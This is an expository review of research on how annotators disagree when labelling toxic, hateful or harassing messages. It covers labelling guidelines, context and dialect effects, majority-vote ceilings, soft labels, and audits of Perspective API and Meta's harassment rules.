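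The experiment probably exaggerates how much guidelines would help with ordinary messages. Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so there was a lot of disagreement to remove. They also tested only one set of guidelines, for hate speech, which may suit written rules better than harassment does because annotators can often identify the group under attack from the text. Guidelines for harassment can't supply the facts about repetition and consent that a single message leaves out.

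### Whether agreement makes a label more valid

A kappa of 0.78 shows that annotators can apply the same rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one. Suppose one developer's guidelines count any message telling a person to leave a public space as harassment, and another's require a threat or a slur. All five annotators would label "People like you should stay off the internet" as harassment under the first guidelines and as harmless under the second. Agreement on the reply would be perfect in both datasets, but at least one of the labels would be wrong about whether Julie was harassed.

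The guidelines may not have changed the annotators' opinions either. Röttger and colleagues told the second group to put their feelings aside, so some annotators may have labelled tweets "not hateful" that they found hateful. If the aim is to learn what people find hateful, those labels are less valid than the conflicting labels from the first group. Developers also have to choose whose beliefs to write into the guidelines, and Röttger and colleagues warn that developers who do not involve marginalised people may disregard minority views.

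But for some purposes, a label is valid because it follows the rule. If a platform wants to know whether a post breaks its policy, an annotator who reports a personal reaction instead has made a mistake. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets exist to train yes-or-no classifiers, which need consistent labels, so dataset creators should ideally use prescriptive annotation. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive annotation for content moderation, with specific rules that reflect the region's hate speech laws and current politics. Röttger and colleagues add that guidelines make disagreement useful in a different way, because it shows either that an annotator misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

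The second case is stronger if the label only has to say whether a message breaks a platform's rule. Even then, high agreement is incomplete evidence, because twenty annotators could misread the guidelines in the same way. The people who wrote the rule could check for this by labelling a sample themselves. If the label has to say whether somebody was harassed, the developer needs evidence from outside the labelling task, such as the targeted person's account. Kim's students reached almost the same kappa as Röttger's second group (0.79) but left out more than half the posts that authors had filed under Bullying.

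### Telling annotators who may be speaking

Annotators can also change their answers when they learn more about who wrote a tweet. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that other readers find rude are ordinary. The researchers collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Some Mechanical Turk workers saw only the tweet, others also saw the dialect that a program had detected, and a third group also saw the writer's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. The table gives the share of answers that called a tweet in African American English offensive.

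| What annotators saw | Offensive to the annotator | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Telling annotators a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race significantly reduced how often they thought the tweet could offend someone, but only the information about race significantly reduced how often they were offended themselves. In every condition, annotators were much more likely to think a tweet could offend someone than to be offended by it, so a developer who just asks whether a tweet "is offensive" may get a mixture of answers to two questions.

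The reason the extra information had this effect is less clear. The annotators may have understood the tweets better, as a reader would after learning that "his ass" can just mean "him". But besides identifying the dialect, the instructions told annotators that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and that some of these words are considered harmless in African American English. The race instructions also included worked examples in which tweets by Black authors were labelled "not toxic", and they warned that people whose responses were "very different from what we're looking for" might get less work. An annotator who wanted to keep earning could have followed these cues without seeing the tweets any differently. Sap and colleagues also mention that some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

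Each condition had a different set of workers (110, 143 and 81 people), but Sap and colleagues do not say whether they assigned workers at random. About three-quarters of the workers were white, so the study provides little evidence about how African American annotators would respond. Its practical use is also limited, because a platform that guessed users' races from their dialect would sometimes be wrong, since not everyone who writes in African American English is African American.

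### Showing the conversation

Someone who reads "Keep the hell out" on its own may take it as an order to leave. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) imagine it as the answer to a question about a film's title. They and two other teams measured how often seeing earlier messages changes a label.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had workers from one pool label 8,018 tweets with the earlier part of the thread visible, and about three months later had the same pool label them without it. Xenos and colleagues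 had annotators label 10,000 news comments, each shown with the comment it replied to, and compared the results with older labels from people who had not seen the parent comments.

| Study | Concept | Labels that changed | More common direction with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Toxicity | 13 of 250 (5.2%) | Towards toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | Abusive language | 1,070 of 8,018 (13%) | Towards harmless |
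| Xenos and colleagues | Toxicity | 5.3% of about 10,000 | Towards harmless |

The different directions make sense given where the messages came from. On Wikipedia, hostile comments can look polite, and "Great argument!" becomes sarcastic once the reader knows that it answers an insult. On Twitter, friends swear at each other. In one of Menini's examples, a user plans to open a phone call by asking whether someone is "fucking handling" an email or ignoring it. Another user's reply, a joke about hanging up that contains the same swear word, looks aggressive by itself. With context, the correlation between swearing and the label "abusive" fell from 0.77 to 0.39, and the share of tweets labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%.

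Menini and colleagues report that annotators who saw the context called fewer tweets abusive as threads got longer, from 12% with one earlier tweet to 6% with more than five. This is partly because the tweets in long threads were milder to begin with. Annotators who saw no context called 20% of the first group abusive and 14% of the second. Seeing the context lowered the share called abusive by about 42% in the shortest threads and 56% in the longest, so longer context still seems to reduce abusive labels, but by less than the drop from 12% to 6% suggests.

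None of the three studies measured how many labels would have changed if annotators had repeated the same task, so some of the changes are probably noise. This is a particular problem for Xenos and colleagues, who compared ten older judgements of each comment with five new ones. The share of annotators calling a comment toxic changed for 34% of comments, but if one of the original ten had called a comment toxic, five new annotators could not produce the same 10% share. The study's figure for changed yes-or-no labels is more informative, although it also compares different people at different times. Menini's sample has another weakness, because many tweets had disappeared before the researchers collected the threads. They could retrieve 38% of the tweets originally labelled abusive, compared with 55% of the others. If the worst tweets were the most likely to disappear, the remaining ones may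 have been unusually easy to excuse.

A change in about 5% of labels is large relative to the number of toxic comments, because nearly all the comments in these samples were harmless with or without context. Pavlopoulos's annotators labelled only 11 comments toxic without context and 16 with it, yet 13 labels changed. The effect on harassment could be larger than the effect on toxicity, because the annotators saw earlier messages in one conversation but nothing else about the sender's history with the recipient.

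Showing annotators more text may not solve this. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed them longer stretches of conversation in early trials, they tended to ignore the context, and the researchers had to add a question about the previous comment to make sure people read it. An annotator paid by the message also has little reason to study Julie's other fifty-nine replies.

### Disagreement that better procedure removes

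Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, tried to work out why Menini's labels had changed. One of them read all 1,070 changed tweets and sorted them by cause. In 55% of cases, annotators needed the context to judge the tweet correctly. In 31%, annotators made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and the context should not have mattered. The other 14% were unclear with or without context, so the label was arbitrary. These shares rest on one reader's judgement, and calling a label a "mistake" assumes that the tweet has a correct one. Still, they suggest that labels often changed because annotators made a mistake or the tweet was unclear, so treating every change as an effect of context would overstate that effect.

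Annotators also disagreed when they had context. Menini's annotators could read the thread, yet pairs of them still gave different answers about 14% of the time. Röttger's detailed guidelines reduced disagreement between pairs of annotators from 26% to 6%, but their opinions may have differed more than their labels. If Röttger and colleagues had then asked the group given these guidelines for their personal views, much of the disagreement might have returned.

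Suppose an annotator learns that Julie has received fifty-nine similar replies that evening. If he had thought the sixtieth was a lone rude remark, this may change his answer. If he was unsure whether to judge the single reply or the whole evening, clearer instructions would settle that. But he may know about all sixty replies, understand the question and still believe that anyone who takes a public position should expect them. Another annotator with the same thread and instructions may believe that nobody should have to put up with them. A platform can tell both annotators which belief to apply, and they will then agree on the label, but this gives neither a reason to think the other was right.

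Some of the disagreement that remains after better instructions and fuller context arises because annotators are inconsistent. None of these experiments asked the same people the same question about the same message twice, so they cannot distinguish a settled opinion from an answer that would have been different the next day.

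## Reanalysis of ratings: what is lost when they become one label

If a developer keeps every annotator's answer, anyone can later count how many of those answers a single label contradicts, without recruiting new annotators. Many developers combine the answers by majority vote, and *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that resolved disagreements this way. Some datasets also record the same person judging the same message more than once, which helps to separate stable opinions from passing ones. The datasets below measured toxicity, offensiveness, hate speech, sentiment or emotion, but not harassment.

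### The most that one label can match

Suppose a share *p* of people call a message harassment. The label "harassment" matches the opinion of a share *p*, and the label "not harassment" matches a share 1 − *p*. The better label therefore matches max(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is never less than half. Across *N* messages, the highest possible agreement between labels and individual people is the average:

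$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(p_i,\;1-p_i)$$

No classifier that gives everyone the same answer can do better than this, however well built. As an example, suppose five annotators have each judged the same ten messages.

| Messages | Split among the five annotators | Answers that match the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5–0 | 20 of 20 |
| 3 | 4–1 | 12 of 15 |
| 3 | 3–2 | 9 of 15 |
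| All 10 | | 41 of 50 |

A model that reproduces every majority label scores 100% against the labels and 82% against the people.

The 82% is an average, so it doesn't show how the nine dissenting answers are distributed among the five annotators. If they are spread as evenly as possible, the model matches four annotators 80% of the time and the fifth 90%. If one annotator dissents on all six split messages, the model matches her only 40% of the time and the other four 92.5% on average. The labels and both overall scores are the same in either case.

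Accuracy against the majority label also counts all mistakes equally, even though a wrong label on a unanimous message contradicts all five raters and a wrong label on a 3–2 message contradicts only three. A model that mislabels the three 3–2 messages and a model that mislabels three unanimous ones both score 70% against the majority labels, but the first agrees with 76% of the individual ratings and the second with only 52%.

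The ceiling limits only agreement with the annotators, so a label that contradicts two of the five may still be right if those two misread the message. Five answers are also a small sample of the public. Even if people divide exactly in half over a message, five annotators always produce a majority, which contains 69% of the annotators on average. The 82% may therefore overestimate how many members of the public would agree with the labels. Careless answers lower the estimate, because they look like disagreement.

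### Whose answers the majority discards

Real datasets contain people like the annotator whom the model matches 40% of the time. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each annotator's answers with the majority labels in three datasets, which covered hate speech, emotions, and sentiment. In the emotion data, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on whether a text expressed disgust. About a third of the 1,481 annotators in the sentiment data also agreed poorly with the majority. Most texts had only three or four annotators, so each person's own answer often helped to form the majority, and their agreement with the other annotators is probably even lower.

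Some of these annotators may have been careless. It would be more worrying if majority vote regularly discarded the answers of one social group, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared groups, though they could do this only for the positive-or-negative data. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators had 0.37, a statistically significant difference. But the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, so many Black annotators agreed with the majority more than the typical white annotator did. Women and men did not differ significantly, and neither did liberals, moderates and conservatives.

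Some later descriptions of the problem make stronger claims. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, concludes that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective. Prabhakaran and colleagues' results fit the claim about race, though the gap is small, but they don't support the claim about men. They also come from a task that has little to do with abuse. The hate speech data had only 18 annotators, too few to compare groups usefully.

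### Estimating settled opinions

An annotator who often disagrees with the majority might have unusual opinions or be clicking at random. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that asking the same person twice helps to tell these apart, because a random answer will often change. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to score classifiers. It aims to compare a classifier with each annotator's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same message many times without remembering earlier answers.

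The method starts by estimating how often people depart from their primary label. Call this probability *f*. With two possible answers, an annotator who judges a message twice contradicts themselves if they depart from their primary label exactly once, so the rate of self-contradiction *r* is 2*f*(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives:

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, each with four to ten judgements of toxicity. The data included 100,696 repeated judgements. Few comments had enough repeats for a separate estimate, so the researchers pooled comments with similar splits among annotators. Where 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes *f* about 18%. The average across the dataset was 12%.

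Next, the method removes the expected effect of these departures from each comment's ratings. If a share *s* of the recorded answers are "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is:

$$s^* = \frac{s-f}{1-2f}$$

Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic and *f* is 18%. The correction then enlarges the majority, estimating that about 65% of settled opinions are "toxic". (The paper's worked example gives 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% unsettled. These figures don't follow from its formula, but the ratio of toxic to non-toxic is almost the same.) If the share of dissenters is smaller than *f*, the method treats all the dissent as noise and the remaining opinions as unanimous. Applying a flat 12% to the ten messages above would raise the ceiling from 82% to about 86%.

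Finally, the researchers draw ten simulated opinions for each comment from the corrected shares and compare the classifier's one answer with all ten. This method can estimate how often a classifier agrees with people on average. But because the simulated opinions do not belong to identifiable people, it would not detect an annotator who agrees with the classifier only 40% of the time.

### From 0.95 to 0.73

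Gordon and colleagues report that performance on the Jigsaw task falls from a ROC AUC of 0.95 to 0.73, but the two figures belong to different models. The best published model scored 0.95 against the combined labels. The 0.73 belongs to a hypothetical "oracle" that always gives the majority answer and would score a perfect 1 against those labels. The researchers also made a fairer comparison by testing one real model both ways, and its ROC AUC fell just as much, from 0.973 to 0.726.

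The oracle's recall was 0.49, so about half of all settled "toxic" opinions concerned comments that most people did not consider toxic. If a platform's users resembled the annotators, removing exactly the comments that the majority called toxic would leave about half of the users' objections unaddressed.

*Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes 0.73 as the most a model could score. The oracle's score is a ceiling for accuracy, as derived above, but not for ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks messages by degree, because the oracle answers only yes or no. Suppose the majority found all ten messages in the earlier example harmless. The oracle would give all ten the same score, for a ROC AUC of 0.5. A model that gave each message the share of annotators who called it harassment (0, 0.2 or 0.4)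 would reach 0.80 against the same fifty answers. The oracle's score is not a ceiling for recall either, since the real model scored 0.499 and the oracle 0.494.

Still, the same method barely changes the scores on tasks where people mostly agree. An oracle that chose the majority's meaning for an ambiguous word matched 99.7% of settled opinions, and one that named the object in a photograph matched 91.1%. But the figure for the credibility of news articles was 62.6%. The method therefore doesn't always produce low scores like the one for toxicity.

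The oracle's ROC AUC depends partly on how *f* is estimated. It is 0.70 without any correction for inconsistency. Estimating *f* by predicting each person's answers from those of similar annotators gives 0.81 rather than 0.73. In every version, disagreement keeps the oracle well below a perfect score.

Gordon and colleagues checked the correction on 577 comments that at least one person had judged three or more times. They treated each person's most common answer as their settled opinion, then tested whether the method could recover the resulting scores from one answer per person. The correction closed only 35.5% of the gap between the original ROC AUC and the one based on settled opinions, and only 27.4% of the gap in accuracy.

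The method also assumes that people are about equally inconsistent on all comments with a similar split, that their opinions don't change between judgements, and that annotators resemble the people who will use the platform. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer will look more settled than they are. The score gives no credit for an answer that a wavering annotator would have accepted. It also gives every annotator one vote, so a platform can still raise its score most easily by pleasing the largest group.

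The most important limit for harassment is that a consistent answer can still be mistaken. An annotator who misunderstands the instructions will probably misunderstand them again next week. One who never sees Julie's other fifty-nine replies may call the sixtieth harmless every time, and the method will count that as a settled opinion.

### How confident classifiers are about contested messages

Training on a single label per post also teaches a classifier to treat posts that annotators disagreed on like posts they agreed on. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined this in HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators marked each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts, so one label per post could match at most about 84% of all the individual answers in the training data. In 43% of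 the test posts that split annotators, they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

The researchers trained a model on majority labels. It gave the majority answer for 80% of unanimous test posts but only 58% of split ones. On posts that annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive", its wrong answers had an average confidence of 71%, even though at most one of the three annotators had given each of those answers. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators could miss many of these errors.

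A score of 58% on split posts may be close to the best possible, because the labels on those posts are partly luck. Suppose the public divides 60–40 over which of two labels a post deserves. When three annotators split two to one on it, their majority will choose the more popular label only 60% of the time, so a model that knew public opinion perfectly would score 60% on such posts. Muhumuza and colleagues instead see the drop from 80% to 58% as a failure that better training cannot repair.

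*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) found that models' confidence fell as disagreement between annotators rose. The models were trained on the combined labels from three datasets, without information on how far annotators had agreed. Confidence correlated with agreement at 0.44 for offensive tweets, 0.37 for posts meant to offend and 0.45 for hate speech. This seems to conflict with the 71%, but the two studies define "confidence" differently. Anand and colleagues measured the average probability that a model gave to the dataset's label during training. If a model gives a 90% probability that a post is harmless, but the post is labelled offensive, its confidence on this measure is at most 10%. A low figure can therefore mean either that the model gave no label a high probability or that it gave a high probability to a different label.

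Sometimes a model is right when it disagrees with the combined label. In the hate speech data, one post used a homophobic slur and told somebody to burn in hell. Combining the raters' answers gave it the label "supportive" and discarded a minority answer of "offensive", which was plainly correct.

### Error, ambiguity, missing context and differing values

When a label discards an annotator's answer, whether that matters depends on why the annotator gave it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) collects explanations for disagreement about toxicity from earlier research and groups the causes into differences between annotators, problems in the comment, unclear tasks and randomness. It distinguishes reducible disagreement, which shrinks as annotators get more time, context or expertise, from irreducible disagreement, which does not. The table below regroups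 the causes by what might remove the disagreement, using the reply "People like you should stay off the internet" as an example.

| Cause | How it might divide annotators | What might remove the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One annotator skims the reply or clicks the wrong button | A second look |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not say whether telling someone to leave counts as harassment | Clearer instructions |
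| Missing context | One annotator guesses that the sender is a friend who is joking | The rest of the conversation |
| Differing values | Both know the facts and the rule, but only one thinks that people who speak in public should put up with such replies | Nothing that annotators can look up |

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses a reclaimed slur as an example of missing context, because whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it. But Chance and colleagues' annotators still disagreed when told what to assume about the writer, so disagreement about one message can have more than one of these causes.

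The categories also overlap in other ways. Suppose Julie quotes one of her insults to condemn it. One annotator may flag her post because he missed the quotation marks, another because she cannot see what Julie was answering, and a third because he thinks nobody should repeat such words. The dataset records the same label for all three.

Zhang and colleagues also describe annotators who flag any comment that contains a swear word, some to save time and others because they object to swearing. Both groups would probably give the same answers if asked twice, so repeated judgements cannot distinguish them. Not every sincere difference is worth preserving. For example, a football fan may find an insult to his own team toxic and the same insult to its rivals harmless, which Zhang and colleagues call a potentially undesirable kind of subjectivity.

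There is less agreement about how to handle differing values. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends reprocessing or filtering the data when a message lacks the necessary information. For subjectivity, it recommends clearer instructions or better categories, as it does for ambiguity. That suits prescriptive annotation, but in descriptive annotation it would remove the subjectivity the developer wants to measure.

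Zhang and colleagues surveyed the literature and did not measure how common each cause of disagreement is. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) hand-classified the disagreements in part of a dataset of offensive tweets as sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information or subjectivity. According to Xu and Jurgens, subjectivity was the most common. But Sandri and colleagues inferred the cause from the tweet, for example from its divisive topic, and an annotator can misread a tweet about a divisive topic as easily as any other.

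Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three annotators review their own disagreements over *ToxiREX*, a dataset of Reddit conversations. The annotators had answered detailed questions about what each toxic comment implied, such as whom it criticised. All three had originally given the same answer for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and accepted different answers that were both true, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. For example, one annotator had read a comment about the Turkish earthquakes as saying that Muslim Turks had suffered harm, while the others had read it as criticising President Erdoğan, and both readings were correct. The annotators attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but valid readings.

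This suggests that a lot of recorded disagreement disappears when people can explain themselves. But Schouten and colleagues examined only 47 of 499 English comments, all of which the annotators had already agreed were toxic. The exercise therefore left out disagreement over whether a comment is toxic at all, which is the disagreement that matters most for a classifier.

HateXplain gives some evidence about why annotators disagree, because they highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of annotators who disagreed over whether a post was hate speech or offensive. In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Ambiguity explains this better than inattention, since two careful people can notice the same slur and disagree about where the instructions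 draw the line. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) also found that offensive-language examples with low agreement still help to train classifiers, which would be surprising if annotators had labeled them at random.

### What a soft label restores and what it hides

Soft labels distinguish messages that a majority vote treats alike. If two of five annotators call the reply to Julie harassment, its label is 40% harassment, while a message that all five find harmless is labeled 0%. With soft labels, a developer can calculate the ceiling before training a classifier, and a platform can choose to review every message that at least 40% of people are likely to object to.

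A share based on five people is a rough estimate. If three of five call a message harassment, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the public who would agree runs from about 15% to 95%. Annotators' mistakes also affect the share. Even a platform that could predict the share perfectly would still have to leave the message up or take it down, so the ceiling would not change. In Muhumuza and colleagues' study, training on soft labels did not significantly improve accuracy on split posts, although it lowered the model's average confidence in its mistakes from 71% to 65%. Accuracy against majority labels is an odd test for soft labels, however, because it does not measure how well a model predicts the size of the split.

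A soft label also hides who disagrees. In the ten-message example, the soft labels are the same whether the annotators share the dissent almost evenly or one woman dissents on all six split messages. Prabhakaran and colleagues make the same objection to datasets that publish only the share of annotators who chose each label. A label of "40% harassment" also doesn't show whether every annotator was torn or two were certain it was harassment and three were certain it was not.

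Annotator-level labels would show that one annotator gave six of the nine dissenting answers. Researchers can also train models on these labels to predict each person's judgement. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to release the labels, along with annotators' demographic information where they can do so responsibly. Neither the labels nor the demographic information would explain why the annotator gave those six answers. A developer would have to ask her whether she misunderstood the instructions, recognised a coded insult that the others missed, or held a stricter view of how strangers should treat one another.

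## Audits of deployed systems: what happens when one label is put to use

Websites and researchers that use a company's classifier act on its scores without seeing the annotators' answers behind them. To audit such a system from outside, researchers send it messages and compare its scores with people's judgements. The two audits below measured toxicity, while the Meta and Reddit rules discussed after them concern harassment itself.

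### Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. Their review found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested it as a classifier in 83 of these, used its scores to study online discussion in 50, graded language models with it in 61, and used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques.

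The service will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with moving to another.

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". The definition requires both conditions, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either one. Suppose that 40 of 100 comments are rude, 25 are likely to drive somebody away, and 20 are both. Annotators following the instructions could label 45 comments toxic, although only 20 meet the definition. A publisher who had read only the definition would not expect the other 25 to be labeled toxic.

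Whether a comment makes someone leave also depends on who reads it. "People like you should stay off the internet" might drive Julie away but keep the blogger's followers reading. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, so toxicity seems to hold some users' attention. This doesn't refute Jigsaw's definition, since the average user could stay longer while the targeted person leaves, but one score per comment cannot represent both reactions.

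Perspective scores each text separately and uses only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. It would score each of the sixty replies to Julie without taking the other fifty-nine into account.

The scores are also easy to misread. A score of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance that a comment is toxic, but Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score *s* is an accurate probability for a dataset like that. On a website where a share *π* of comments are toxic, the probability *q* that a comment with this score is toxic is then given by:

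$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

For a score of 0.9, the first fraction on the right is 9. If 10% of the website's comments are toxic, the second fraction is 1/9, so *q* is 50%. If only 2% are toxic, *q* is about 16%. With the same threshold of 0.9, one website could be right half the time while another removes mostly harmless comments.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. It had a good reason to retrain, because slurs and coded insults change, but the results of older studies were then no longer comparable with newer ones. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to test whether language models produce abuse, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. This cut the number labelled toxic by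 49%, although neither the prompts nor any annotator's judgment had changed.

Other researchers found that Perspective treated some groups' language differently. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In another test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders can measure these gaps but can't trace them to the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text, because Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were. The experiments on instructions and context suggest that each could matter.

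Some researchers used Perspective to label a dataset, trained a model on those labels, and then used Perspective again to grade the model. If Perspective scores every friendly use of a swear word as toxic, the new model learns to do the same and is graded as correct. The grading doesn't compare either model with a person's judgement. However, Hartmann and colleagues point out that the amount of criticism is not evidence that Perspective was worse than competing tools, because Jigsaw published far more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs.

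### The 2021 audit

Kumar and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the toxicity ratings from their survey. Jigsaw has since retrained the model, so the results are out of date, but they still help show what an audit can measure. The table gives, for several score ranges, the share of comments that at least three of five annotators rated "moderately toxic" or worse.

| Perspective's score | Comments that a majority found at least moderately toxic |
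|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 51% |

The share rises steadily with the score, so Perspective ranked comments sensibly on average. (For the highest range, a caption in the paper gives 45% rather than 51%.) The shares are far too low if the scores are probabilities, but unsurprising for a tool scaled to an even split of toxic and non-toxic comments. By the formula above, a score of 0.9 would mean a 50% chance of toxicity on any source where a tenth of comments are toxic.

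Kumar and colleagues report that their participants disagreed with Perspective about half the time in the highest range. This figure describes majority verdicts, not the share of participants who disagreed about each comment. The study also counted a comment as benign if its median rating was "slightly toxic", though an annotator forced to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" might have called some of those comments toxic. The 49% therefore includes comments that most annotators found a little toxic, as well as comments that nobody minded.

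The correlation between Perspective's scores and the annotators' ratings was 0.39, which Kumar and colleagues call weak. It should be compared with the highest correlation any classifier could reach from the text alone. Hu and Collier estimated that the text explains 24.3% of the variation in individual ratings from this survey, which puts that maximum at about 0.49, the square root of 0.243. Averaging five ratings per comment cancels out some of the differences between annotators and raises the maximum to about 0.78. Kumar and colleagues don't specify whether they used individual ratings or averages, so Perspective reached either four-fifths or half of the possible correlation. Their sample also contained few comments with very high or very low scores, which lowers a correlation.

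### Model error and disagreement

Kumar and colleagues then read the 200 comments on which Perspective and the annotators differed most. In half of them Perspective's score was too high, and 82 of those 100 contained swearing that the annotators did not find toxic. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although all five annotators had rated it "not at all toxic". It gave 0.21 to "nofuckingbody" and 0.93 to the same words with spaces between them. Nobody in the survey held the opinion that the classifier's score implied, and removing spaces should not make a comment harmless, so these are plain errors rather than disagreements about what counts as toxic.

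Among the 100 comments that Perspective scored too low, 39 attacked women, LGBTQ+ people or other minorities, and nine threatened violence or rape. Another 17 were political messages. One of these called a party's politicians clowns. Annotators gave it an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Perspective gave it 0.48. It is less clear that Perspective scored this comment too low, because five other annotators might have cared less about insults to politicians.

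Choosing the comments with the largest gaps between Perspective's score and the annotators' average favours comments on which people agreed, so these 200 cannot show that plain error is Perspective's main problem. If all five annotators find a comment harmless, their average is 0 and the gap can be as large as 1. If three find it harmless and two find it extremely toxic, their average is 0.4, so the gap cannot exceed 0.6 and the comment is unlikely to be chosen.

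Scoring a classifier separately on unanimous and divided comments would better distinguish model error from annotator disagreement. Suppose it flags 100 comments, and a majority of annotators consider 49 of them harmless. If the annotators were unanimous about 20 of the 49, a better model could clear those without contradicting anyone. Clearing any of the other 29 would match the majority's judgment but contradict one or two annotators. Kumar and colleagues published Perspective's accuracy in each score range but did not separate unanimous comments from divided ones, so their audit cannot show how much of the 49% a better model would have removed.

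Some failures come from using a classifier to measure something it was not built to measure. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress. The F1 score never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold the researchers tried. Politicians can be uncivil without using toxic language, and changing the threshold does not make a toxicity score measure incivility.

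Kumar and colleagues also tested a feature that Instagram introduced in December 2019, which warns people who are about to post a comment similar to ones that users have reported. They used an account with no audience to type in 200 comments from their dataset. The warning appeared for 41 of the 150 toxic comments (27%) and for none of the 50 benign ones.

Disagreement among annotators explains little of this shortfall, because at least three of five had rated each of the 150 comments "very toxic" or worse. But the comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and may not have resembled what people report on Instagram. A company might also accept many misses in a feature that interrupts people while they type. None of the 50 attempts with benign comments triggered a warning, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%. Most comments on Instagram are presumably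 harmless, so even a false-positive rate of a few per cent could make most of the warnings wrong.

### Rules that wait for a report

Meta has long accepted that text alone cannot settle some cases. When it extended its protections for public figures, Meta's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) explained that the company would rely on context from the person receiving the abuse because "what is 'unwanted' can be subjective". Meta also calls harassment "highly personal by nature" and harder to detect with technology than other violations.

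Meta's current published rules put this into practice by making some protections depend on who the targeted person is and whether they complain. Private adults are protected from statements that advocate excluding them only if they report the statements themselves. "People like you should stay off the internet" arguably advocates exclusion, so whether the rules protect Julie from it would depend on whether she is a private adult and whether she reports it herself.

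| If Julie is | What the rule on exclusion allows |
|---|---|
| A child who is not a public figure | Removal without a report from her |
| A private adult | Removal if she reports it |
| An adult known mainly for journalism or activism | No removal under this rule |

A classifier that reads only the reply must give it the same score in every row, so at least one score will be wrong. Meta goes further with descriptions of a private adult's body, which can break its rules if that person reports them, even when they are neutral or positive. A woman who gets "you have lovely legs" from a stranger every morning may have good reason to report it, though no list of abusive words would contain that phrase.

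This arrangement resembles the legal tests that combine the targeted person's view with an outside standard. For these categories, Meta's rule requires both a message that fits one of them and a complaint from Julie herself. The rule therefore depends on information that annotators cannot supply, namely whether she complained.

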